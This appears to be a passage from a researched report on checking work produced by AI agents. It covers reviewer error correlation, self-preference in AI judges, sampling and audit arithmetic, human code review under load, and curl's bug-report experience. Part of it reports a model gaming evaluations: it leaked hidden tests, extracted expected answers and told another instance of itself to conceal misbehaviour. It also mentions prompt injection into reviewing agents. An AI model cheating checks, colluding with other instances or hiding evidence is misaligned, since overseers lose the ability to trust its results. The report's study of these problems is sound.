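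Question difficulty seems to explain little of the correlation between leading models on this dataset. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by how a group of weaker models did, the correlation barely changed. Even if the models erred together because the questions were hard enough to mislead any good judge, someone relying on their approvals would have the same problem, since hard deliverables are where a second opinion is most needed.

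If a correlation of 0.56 applied to the two reviewers in the opening example, the second would catch 35% of what the first missed, and 3.8% of the approved reports would be defective. These figures are closer to the pessimistic row than to the independent one. But they are only illustrative, because choosing between two answers is a different task from looking for defects in one.

The correlation may be even higher for analyses and forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. A manager who checks a model's market forecast by asking two other models could easily get the same mistake from all three.

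Having several models vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that if every pair of models has the same correlation, adding models need not bring the error rate to zero.

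### Models that favour their own answers

A producing agent and a review agent often run on the same model, so the reviewer may in effect be judging its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether models acting as judges favour their own answers to medical questions. A judge might prefer its own answer because it really is better, so the study compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the rankings other models gave that same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did.

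Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, and removing the scoring guide didn't weaken it. This makes sense if a model favours its own answer because it finds the same reasoning convincing, rather than because it recognises the author. Hiding the author's name would then not remove the cause of the bias.

Self-preference varies between tasks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found it in every judge tested on tasks involving images, though the effect was small for GPT-4o, and also found signs of favouritism between different models of the same family. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that used leading models to grade one another, found no strong pattern of this kind. An organisation therefore can't assume a standard correction, but it can test for self-preference by having an outside model and a person judge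 some of the same work.

### Whether agents should check agents

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can make verification appear to improve while the work becomes less reliable. In their model, checking a task then costs either what a human expert would charge or ξ/K, whichever is lower, where K is computing power and ξ (xi) is a constant. As computing power grows, ξ/K falls toward zero, so almost every task eventually fits within the budget for checking.

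In the earlier example of 100 tasks, agents could do 70 cheaply and people could afford to check 45 of those. If agents do the checking, the measured verifiable share could rise from 45% to 70% even if no one gets better at detecting errors. Catalini and colleagues suppose that checker and producer share failure modes. To model this, they take the rate at which agents' work drifts from what people intended and multiply it by κ (kappa), a factor much greater than 1. True reliability can then fall while measured verification holds steady or rises.

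This argument is conditional, because the model contains no estimate of κ. Correlation alone can't explain a κ above 1, because a reviewer that misses all of the producer's errors still adds no defects to the work. The harm has to come from what people do with the approval, such as accepting work they would otherwise have held back or checked themselves.

Suppose again that an agent produces 1,000 reports, 200 of them defective. People have time to check 300, and as before they catch 80% of the defects in the reports they check, with a false alarm rate of 10%. A review agent can check all 1,000, but it catches only 50% of defects, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

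| Arrangement | Share checked | Reports used | Defective among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check 300 and nobody uses the rest | 30% | 228 | 5.3% |
| The agent checks all 1,000 and people check none | 100% | 860 | 11.6% |
| People check 300 and the firm uses the rest unchecked | 30% | 928 | 16.4% |
| People check 300 and the agent checks the rest | 100% | 830 | 9.9% |

Catalini and colleagues fear a move from the first row to the second, where the share checked rises from 30% to 100% but the share of defective work more than doubles. Going from the third row to the fourth has the same effect on the share checked, but the work gets better. So the warning applies where agent review replaces better checks or justifies using work that people had held back, but not where the alternative was no check at all, as with many of the changes at the company that He and colleagues studied.

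There is good evidence that review agents find real defects. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard coding problems, and another reviewed them without running any code and rewrote them if necessary. Without review, 71.6% of GPT-5.5's programs passed the hidden tests. After review by Claude Opus 4.7, 89.7% did. The review fixed 26 programs that had failed and broke 5 that had passed. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, 84.5% passed, so even a reviewer with the same training as the producer can catch some of its errors.

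In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou, a software developer, explains why review by agents can work. He runs many review agents on each change, each told to attack it from a different angle. He accepts that they share blind spots and raise false alarms, but argues that a reviewer only has to find one thing worth a second look, while the agent writing the code has to get everything right at once. He doesn't claim to have measured how much the reviewers catch, and he relies on tests he has read himself and on his own final check.

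His argument works for findings but not for approvals. If a reviewer backs a finding with a failing test, the shop can confirm the bug whichever model found it, even if the models' errors are correlated. An approval gives the shop nothing to confirm. Its value depends entirely on how likely the reviewer was to notice a problem if there was one, and shared errors make that less likely. An organisation can therefore make good use of a review agent's findings long before it has reason to rely on its approvals.

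### Work made to pass the check

Catch rates can also fall after an organisation has measured them, because the agents producing the work start to pass the check without serving its purpose. This can happen without any apparent dishonesty. Suppose a test checks that a £60 order ships free. An agent that revises its code until the test passes might fix the rule for all orders or add an exception that happens to cover £60, and either change would pass.

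A reviewer that catches a defect 80% of the time on a single attempt can be a much weaker barrier to an agent that can keep trying. If the agent can't fix the defect but keeps rewriting the work, and each version has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. Developers also train models by rewarding them for passing automated checks, which can favour any method that passes.

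In June, METR (2026) found that cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol had made it almost impossible to measure what the model could do. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as trying to score better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

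| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Someone who saw only which attempts passed would have estimated its time horizon to be more than 20 times higher than someone who looked at how they passed. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication.

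The evaluation also exposed a risk specific to agents that check other agents. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A review agent reads text written by the agent it is checking, so its operator should make sure that it examines any instructions in that text rather than following them.

Most work that passes a check without serving its purpose involves no cheating. In METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions, agents scored about 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, after adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human work. The type of failure also changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its changes passed the tests without doing the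 job. The next two models improved largely because failures shifted toward poor code quality, and then code quality failures became less common.

Test scores also appeared to improve faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR includes only the models that led the field at their release. A real difference would be worrying, because a check becomes less informative as producers learn to pass it.

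### A different model or different evidence

The usual remedy for shared errors is a reviewer from another model family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A fresh Opus session found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two Opus sessions together found 64 (42.7%).

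The two reviewers still tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the planted errors but only 31% of those the first reviewer had missed. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a better one, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the same-model reviewer. The study is a single author's preprint, and nobody checked its automated scoring by hand, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

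Xiang and colleagues show that review by a different model can even do harm. When GPT-5.5 reviewed programs by Claude Opus 4.7, the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the reviewer broke far more programs than it repaired. Their reviewers rewrote the code, though, so a reviewer that could only comment would have done less damage. The best approach in their experiment was to have the stronger model write the program in the first place.

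Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones makes the judges' errors more independent but also more frequent. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was more accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies on one dataset and less accurate on the other.

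Changing the evidence a reviewer sees may help more than changing the reviewer's model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which several models voted on risky proposals. They approved 62.9% of the proposals when they all read the same evidence, compared with 22.9% when the check used independent sources. A reviewer checking a financial report, for example, would recompute the figures from the company's accounts instead of reading the producing agent's summary of them. This requires that an independent source exists and that someone pays for access to it.

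Using different methods of checking can have a similar effect. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that examines reasoning one step at a time with two models that judged whole solutions. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only 2. Disagreement between checkers is therefore a good reason for a person to review the solution, though, as with the vote on Colombian law, the user still can't tell from it which checker to believe.

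Starting a new session for the review is a weaker precaution than it seems. In Song's experiment, a reviewer that had not seen the conversation that produced the work did only slightly better than one that had, and the difference was not statistically significant. Also withholding the original request seemed to help two weaker models but not GPT-5.4, though Song didn't test whether those differences could be due to chance.

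### Tests the producer can't see

An agent can't tailor its work to a test it doesn't know about. The shop could give the producing agent ten tests and keep another ten, with different order totals and discount codes, for the final check. If nearly all of the agent's work passes the visible tests but much of it fails the hidden ones, the agent has probably tailored it to the visible ones.

METR's experience shows that leaving tests out of the instructions isn't enough to hide them. The agent must also be unable to reach them from its working environment or learn about them through trial submissions. Each result the agent gets back reveals a little about the test, so repeated submissions gradually expose it. It's best to keep some tests for a single use and replace any that the agent has seen.

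A hidden test can also reject valid work, as OpenAI found, and this may explain many of the failures in Shen and colleagues' stricter tests. A person should check a failure against the specification before treating it as proof of a defect.

### Planting defects to measure the catch rate

An organisation can measure its own reviewer by planting defects in work. It copies deliverables that people have checked thoroughly, adds one realistic defect to each copy in one group, and leaves the other copies unchanged. It then puts them all through the ordinary review. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of planted defects it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of unchanged copies it flags. The altered copies have to stay out of real use, which rules out planting a defect in a change that might be merged automatically.

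Small trials give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%. Several defects in the same document provide less information than the same number in separate documents, because a reviewer that misunderstands the document may miss them all. *We Fixed the Scorer First* withdrew one of its own results on planted defects after correcting for this kind of grouping.

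The same trial can measure what a second reviewer adds. If the first reviewer misses 20 of 100 defects and the second finds 4 of those 20, the second's relevant catch rate is 20%, however well it does on the full set. Twenty misses are again too few for a precise figure, so the organisation should keep adding results over time and repeat the trial when either model changes.

Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. A wrong number inserted into a finished report often contradicts the next paragraph, whereas an agent that started from the wrong number would have made the rest of the report consistent with it. Having a model invent the defects, as Song did, may also leave out mistakes the model can't recognise. Defects that escaped earlier checks and later caused trouble are better for testing, although they over-represent the kinds of defect those checks tended to miss.

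Planting defects also can't show how common defects are in the real work, which the calculation at the start of this section needs. To estimate that, people have to check a sample of the deliverables, including some that the agent approved.

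## Choosing what people still check

When reviewers can't check everything properly, an organisation has to choose which work they check. It can ask them to review everything, review by risk tier, review a random sample, or review only what agents escalate.

Suppose the online shop's agents produce 1,000 changes a month and its reviewers have time to check 100 properly. A defect costs £5,000 in the 100 changes that touch payments or logins, and £100 in the other 900. A tenth of the changes in each group are defective, so using them all unchecked would cost £59,000. A proper review catches 80% of defects, and I assume that a review in a tenth of the time catches 20%. The review agent escalates 100 changes, including half the defective ones in each group, which is close to the best result in Shen and colleagues' test.

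| Rule | Costly defects caught, of 10 | Cheap defects caught, of 90 | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, briefly | 2 | 18 | £11,800 |
| Review the risky tier | 8 | 0 | £40,000 |
| Review a random 100 | 0.8 | 7.2 | £4,720 |
| Review what the agent escalates | 4 | 36 | £23,600 |

Reviewing every change would be the best rule if the shop had ten times the reviewers, because it catches defects that nobody thought to look for. With too few reviewers, each change gets only a quick look, and reviewers miss the defects that a quick look doesn't reveal. This is hard to see in the records, which list a review for every change, but the share of approvals without comments tends to rise.

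Reviewing by risk tier works best here only because the shop knows where the expensive defects will be. It misses a costly defect in a change that looks harmless, like the one-line change at Anthropic that would have stopped users from logging in. If only half of the costly changes fell into the reviewed tier, the rule would avoid £20,400, less than escalation does. The shop should record the tier of every change so that it can see when an incident traces back to one marked as low-risk. Tiers also affect waiting times. Practitioners disagree about whether review policies slow work down, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* proposes that the answer depends on whether a policy sends people all changes or only the ones that matter.

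A random sample catches few defects, but it is the only one of the three partial rules that shows how common defects are in the whole stream. When a sample contains no defects, the reviewer can't tell whether the stream is clean or the sample missed a rare problem.

Escalation catches only the problems that the checking agent recognises or is unsure about, so it misses anything that agent is confidently wrong about, including errors it shares with the agent that did the work. When escalation fails, the checking agent may just escalate less often, which looks like an improvement in the work.

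The rules work better together. I would spend most of the review hours on the risky tier, some on escalations, and a fixed share on a random sample of everything else, because that sample is the only regular test of whether the tiers and escalations are missing something.

### What a random sample can show

If 1% of a large stream of deliverables is defective, the chance that n randomly drawn items are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 299 items (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). So if a team draws 299 items at random and all of them are sound, it can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the stream is defective.

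For any other defect rate p, the number of items to check is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. If a team checks n items and finds no defects, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. A plan that tolerates one defective item needs 473 items instead of 299, and the team has to choose between the two plans before it starts.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every defect in the sample. If they catch only 80%, they need to check 373 items and find no defects to support the same claim.

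Small samples say very little about rare defects.

| Defect rate to rule out | Sound items needed | Chance that 299 items include such a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3% |

Suppose one change in 1,000 deletes customer records, at a cost of £200,000. That adds an average of £200 to the cost of each change, compared with £59 for all other defects in the shop's example. A sample of 299 changes would probably include no such deletion, and the team would report that its work was at least 99% sound. Even if that were true, it would be a poor reason to stop reviewing changes that can delete records.

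The result also applies only to the stream the sample came from. If the shop upgrades its producing agent halfway through, the 150 sound items drawn since the upgrade show only that the new defect rate is below about 2%. New instructions or a different kind of task can change the rate just as much. At 10 items a month, the team would need two and a half years to reach 299, and its agents will almost certainly change before then. A smaller team can therefore expect to detect a large deterioration from its sample, but not to show that the defect rate is low.

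Random samples are also an inefficient way to measure how well reviewers perform, and planting defects gives a better estimate. Jarmak illustrates the problem with random samples using 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A proportional sample of 100 contains two defects, so a single miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

### Whether a person should review every change

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that letting agents write code while people remain the mandatory reviewers is a dead end. Reviewers struggle to find subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code. In practice, he argues, they approve it because it looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too long. Review capacity also doesn't grow with the agents' output, so the time the agents save is lost waiting for review. In a shorter essay, Monperrus gives the rule "never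 pair an infinite producer with a finite checker" and extends the argument to research papers.

Organisations disagree about whether people should review code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, quote an instruction that StrongDM, a software company, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which produces a version of the Linux operating system. Both organisations require a person to review every pull request, for security and so that a person is responsible.

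Monperrus's proposal is milder than StrongDM's rule. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. People would also step in when an agent reports uncertainty. This combines risk tiers with escalation, so he disagrees with the other side mainly about routine changes.

His criticism of human review is more convincing than his case for replacing it with agents. He claims that agents can meet every goal of code review, but he presents no new experiment, and the catch rates measured so far are too low to support that claim for finding defects. To guard against missed defects, he mainly proposes that several agents must agree before a change goes through, but this helps less than he suggests if they miss the same defects. He also accepts that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent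 inside a change, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

*3100 Opinions* gathers practitioners' reasons for automating code review or keeping it human from a random sample of 3,100 articles, blog posts and Reddit threads. Language models extracted claims and quotations, and the researchers assembled these into a theory of causes and effects. People who favour automation make the same argument about review capacity as Monperrus, and add that an agent can comment within minutes. People who want to keep human review argue that nobody really owns code that no person has read closely, and that senior developers pass on what they know through reviews. They also say that authors take more care when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

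Such a collection over-represents enthusiasts and vendors. It shows which arguments people make, but not which are right. The researchers say their theory is untested.

They also found that human review was recovering in public GitHub projects. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Human review declined over the same months at the company that He and colleagues studied. But 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests had been examined only by the developer who set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

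A team can test Monperrus's claim on its own routine changes. It would randomly choose which changes get a human review in addition to the agent's, then have experts check a sample from each group for defects. If the two groups have similar defect rates, the human review is catching little. The team would need several hundred changes to detect a small difference, and the test wouldn't measure what reviewers learn or whether anyone feels responsible for the code.

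### Why human review weakens under load

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. All four researchers worked at Microsoft during the study. About 9% of the people they invited responded, so the survey may over-represent those with strong views.

Reviewing takes effort, so busy reviewers have an incentive to cut it short. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". In the survey, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% said less often. More than half found reviewing more draining than before.

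Fluent output makes it easier to stop checking early. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions* say that neat, conventional code lowers their guard, so they examine it less and approve it faster. Reviewers also can't rely on an author's reputation as they once did. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees used to review reliable colleagues' work lightly, but now scrutinizes every change as he would an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the colleague wrote or read. Teams should therefore set risk tiers by what a change could damage and give little weight to who submitted it.

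A reviewer may also lack the context to judge what a change is for. Among respondents, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain their changes, while 26% said less often. Yet written descriptions seem to have improved, as 47% said descriptions lacked needed context less often than before and 20% said more often. An agent can write a complete description of a change that its supposed author doesn't understand. A reviewer can find this out by asking the author a question the description doesn't answer.

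Careful reading achieves little if the reviewer can't stop the work. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. In the survey, 15% said that at least half the time, changes they wanted to review were merged before they could review them. One interviewee mentioned pressure to merge three pull requests a week to do well in performance reviews. An organisation can test its gate by having a reviewer reject a harmless change and seeing whether anyone can still merge it.

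Giving reviewers an AI tool didn't clearly relieve the load. Most respondents felt that AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with long queues are more likely to turn to AI. Having authors review their own work before asking someone else to was the practice most often rated as helpful, followed by telling reviewers what the change was meant to achieve. Newman and colleagues didn't measure whether either practice led to fewer defects.

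### Testing whether anyone understands the work

A record of reviews doesn't show whether anyone understood the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing people's understanding directly at companies that use AI to develop AI.

The study starts with data from 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. A change counts as AI-assisted if it carries a recognisable mark, such as a coding agent's signature. The study also separates out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, whether or not those accounts used AI.

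| Merged changes | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 1.82 |
| AI-assisted | None detected | 71% | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 0.80 |

The gap between 79% and 71% is weaker evidence than it looks. It disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight repositories by contributors instead of changes, so a few busy repositories probably account for it. The first row also includes some AI-assisted work, because many tools leave no mark. The high-volume accounts do get less review, but in repositories that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June.

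Human comments fell much further than the review rate. For changes with no detected AI use, they dropped from 3.96 per 1,000 lines in early 2024 to 1.82. Most of this drop comes from changes getting larger, although Bodkin and colleagues take it as a sign of reduced attention. Their figures imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. AI-assisted changes also got about 1.1 comments each, although they averaged about 770 lines.

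In the proposed audit, independent auditors choose a substantial piece of work, such as an experiment or a new component. They study it without telling the team responsible, then call the team to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles an oral examination and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The team can use tools to find and display the work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.

At least one person has to give an adequate answer on each important aspect of the work. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process behind it, and be reasonably familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since the field often can't. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the team can appeal. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has closed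 the gap in its understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything.

One of the paper's two fictional cases shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has built a system that tests versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. Every change has passed its tests and been reviewed. The team lead explains the design well and says that the ranking leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the code replaces the missing scores with the median of the other runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first using results it never produced. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

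In the other case, an engineer gets an odd test result, reruns the test, gets a normal result, and publishes that one without finding the cause of the first. The reasoning is flawed, but the engineer understands what happened, so the team passes. A pass therefore shows that somebody understands the work, but the work may still be wrong.

Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully if an audit might follow. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. But they also discuss the "moral crumple zone", the position of someone who takes the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. A reviewer who has to sign off 50 long changes a day is close to that position, so an organisation that wants to hold people accountable also has to limit how much each of them approves.

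The number of audits needed comes from the same arithmetic as the 299 items. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If a tenth would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance. Nobody has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 50 hours per audit. That is too much for ordinary work, but a manager could use the central idea by asking whoever accepted an analysis to explain its riskiest assumption without AI, and then asking one follow-up question.

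### What experts notice in work that runs

Some faults don't show up when somebody reruns the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agent couldn't see the original paper. The people who wrote the original then graded the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

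The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choices of data and experiments unprincipled and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings, although the experiments were too weak to support them. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the numbers without revealing any of these problems. Someone has to know the question well to see that answering it required a different dataset.

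The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the experts, and in dozens of rounds the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats but carried on in the same direction. A rule that called in a person after three failed reviews could have caught the problem early. An expert would probably also have helped more by checking the choice of data at the start than by reviewing the finished paper, because both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

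Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an agent had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but Kirgis and colleagues have not yet tested newer models.

### Where future reviewers will come from

All of these rules depend on people who are good at checking, and people have traditionally learned to check work by doing it themselves and having someone more experienced correct it. If agents take over the junior tasks, fewer people may get that practice. Catalini and colleagues make this argument in their economic model, and practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions* describe a vicious circle in which people learn less from shallow reviews, so their next reviews are even shallower.

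The most direct evidence comes from randomised experiments by J. H. Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging than those who didn't, and they weren't significantly faster on average. Reading code and debugging make up much of a reviewer's work. But learning one library is much narrower than becoming a senior reviewer, and the experiments don't show whether people catch up later.

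Newman and colleagues' survey offers some indirect support. Of the developers who could compare, 62% said reviews now felt less like mentoring and 19% disagreed. Half said reviewing had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. They were almost evenly split on whether it had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the codebase. But these are experienced people's impressions of their own reviews, and only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI-assisted coding arrived. Nobody has yet shown that the supply of competent reviewers is shrinking.

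The opposite effect is also possible. Some practitioners say reviewing agents' code has trained them to spot subtle bugs. Monperrus expects agents to explain changes better than a busy colleague would, but accepts that teams could lose informal conversations. He recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for that loss.

An organisation can use the random sample to train people at low cost. A junior reviewer can check the sampled items and write down a verdict on each before an experienced colleague checks them. The junior gets practice on real work and quick corrections, and the organisation can measure whether the junior's catch rate is improving.

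## Receiving agent-produced work from outside the organisation

An organisation can slow its own agents down when the review queue gets too long, but it can't control how fast outsiders send it work. When work passes between organisations, the sender keeps the benefit of producing it with less effort, while the receiver has to check it. One respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* considered it unfair if AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

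The receiver also knows less about the work, because a stranger's work usually arrives without the instructions, logs and test results that a manager can look up for the company's own agents. Polished writing no longer shows that the sender understands the work, because an agent can produce it.

### Why a receiver closes the door

Suppose a submission costs $1 to make and $50 to check, and one in 20 is worth $500 to the receiver. Checking 20 submissions costs $1,000 and brings in $500, so the receiver loses $500. The receiver can't tell which one is good without checking, so it does better to refuse all 20, including the one worth ten times what it costs to check. Checking breaks even only if at least one submission in ten is good.

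The senders have no reason to hold back. If an accepted submission earns its sender 100, in money or reputation, then one with a one-in-twenty chance of acceptance is worth 5 on average and costs only 1 to produce.

A cheap filter can change the receiver's decision. Suppose it costs 1 per submission, stops 80% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 10% of the good ones. On average, it passes 3.8 bad submissions and 0.9 good ones from each batch of 20. A submission fee can deter senders whose work is unlikely to succeed. With a fee of 5, a sender with a one-in-twenty chance of success pays 6 in total for an expected return of 5 and should stay away, while a sender with an even chance still expects a net gain of 44. The last row below assumes that the fee deters 14 of the 19 bad submissions.

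| Arrangement | Submissions checked | Receiver's cost | Receiver's income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 20 | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter first | 4.7 | 255 | 450 | +195 |
| Charge a fee of 5 | 6 | 300 | 530, including 30 in fees | +230 |

The filter has to stop about 60% of the bad submissions to break even. The best review agent in Shen and colleagues' test caught 55% of defective changes and wrongly flagged 6% of sound ones. A filter that did only as well would leave the receiver about 25 short of breaking even. Those defective changes had already passed a project's tests, though, so careless submissions should be easier to spot.

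The fee works only if senders can judge their own work fairly well. Otherwise it will also deter capable newcomers who lack confidence, and careless senders who trust the agent will still pay it. If the fee deterred nobody, it would have to be 25 to cover the receiver's loss.

Refusing everything is also worse than the zero in the table implies. It leaves the receiver where it would have been if nobody had written, but if the good submission was a warning about a security hole, an attacker could still find the hole.

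### Open source: curl's bug reports

The free program curl transfers data over the internet and runs on phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recounts in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project began paying outsiders who reported security vulnerabilities in April 2019. By July 2025, it had paid just over $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

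By then, however, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, and about 20% were "AI slop", according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl, and only Stenberg worked on it full time. At those rates, the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours checking reports for each genuine vulnerability.

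In its account of a talk Stenberg gave in early 2026, LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes how the maintainers tried to discourage careless reporters. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

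The reports got better from March. Slop was no longer a problem, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities rose to 15 or 16%, at least as high as before the AI reports began (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Stenberg told the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se that the main reason was better tools, not the end of the payments (*New problem*). Developers from more than two dozen other projects told him they had seen the same trend.

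If each report took as long to check as before, and 15% were genuine, the team would need between 10 and 80 hours of checking per vulnerability. By the measure used in the worked example, enough reports were now genuine to make checking worthwhile. But by May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them (*The pressure*, 2026). That month, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier (*[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). In June, he apologised for not having merged more of the waiting pull requests, because the security reports had kept him from reviewing them (*[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*). So even when submissions are worth checking on average, a receiver can have too few people to check them.

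The curl project took no vulnerability reports in July. Its maintainers rested and caught up on neglected pull requests, and Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly their best decision in a long while. He acknowledged that they couldn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. The pause did carry a risk. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which under rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. If that report had arrived on 1 July, it might have waited a month.

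Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post less serious reports publicly, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw and doesn't reduce the work per report. He also says the project can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because the international system that numbers them has an appeals process, and someone else could use it to register a flaw that curl had dismissed.

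At the end of October, curl applied to receive agent-made reports from Anthropic's scanning service. The first e-mail, on 5 November, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes how the maintainers judged them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the vulnerability | 1 |

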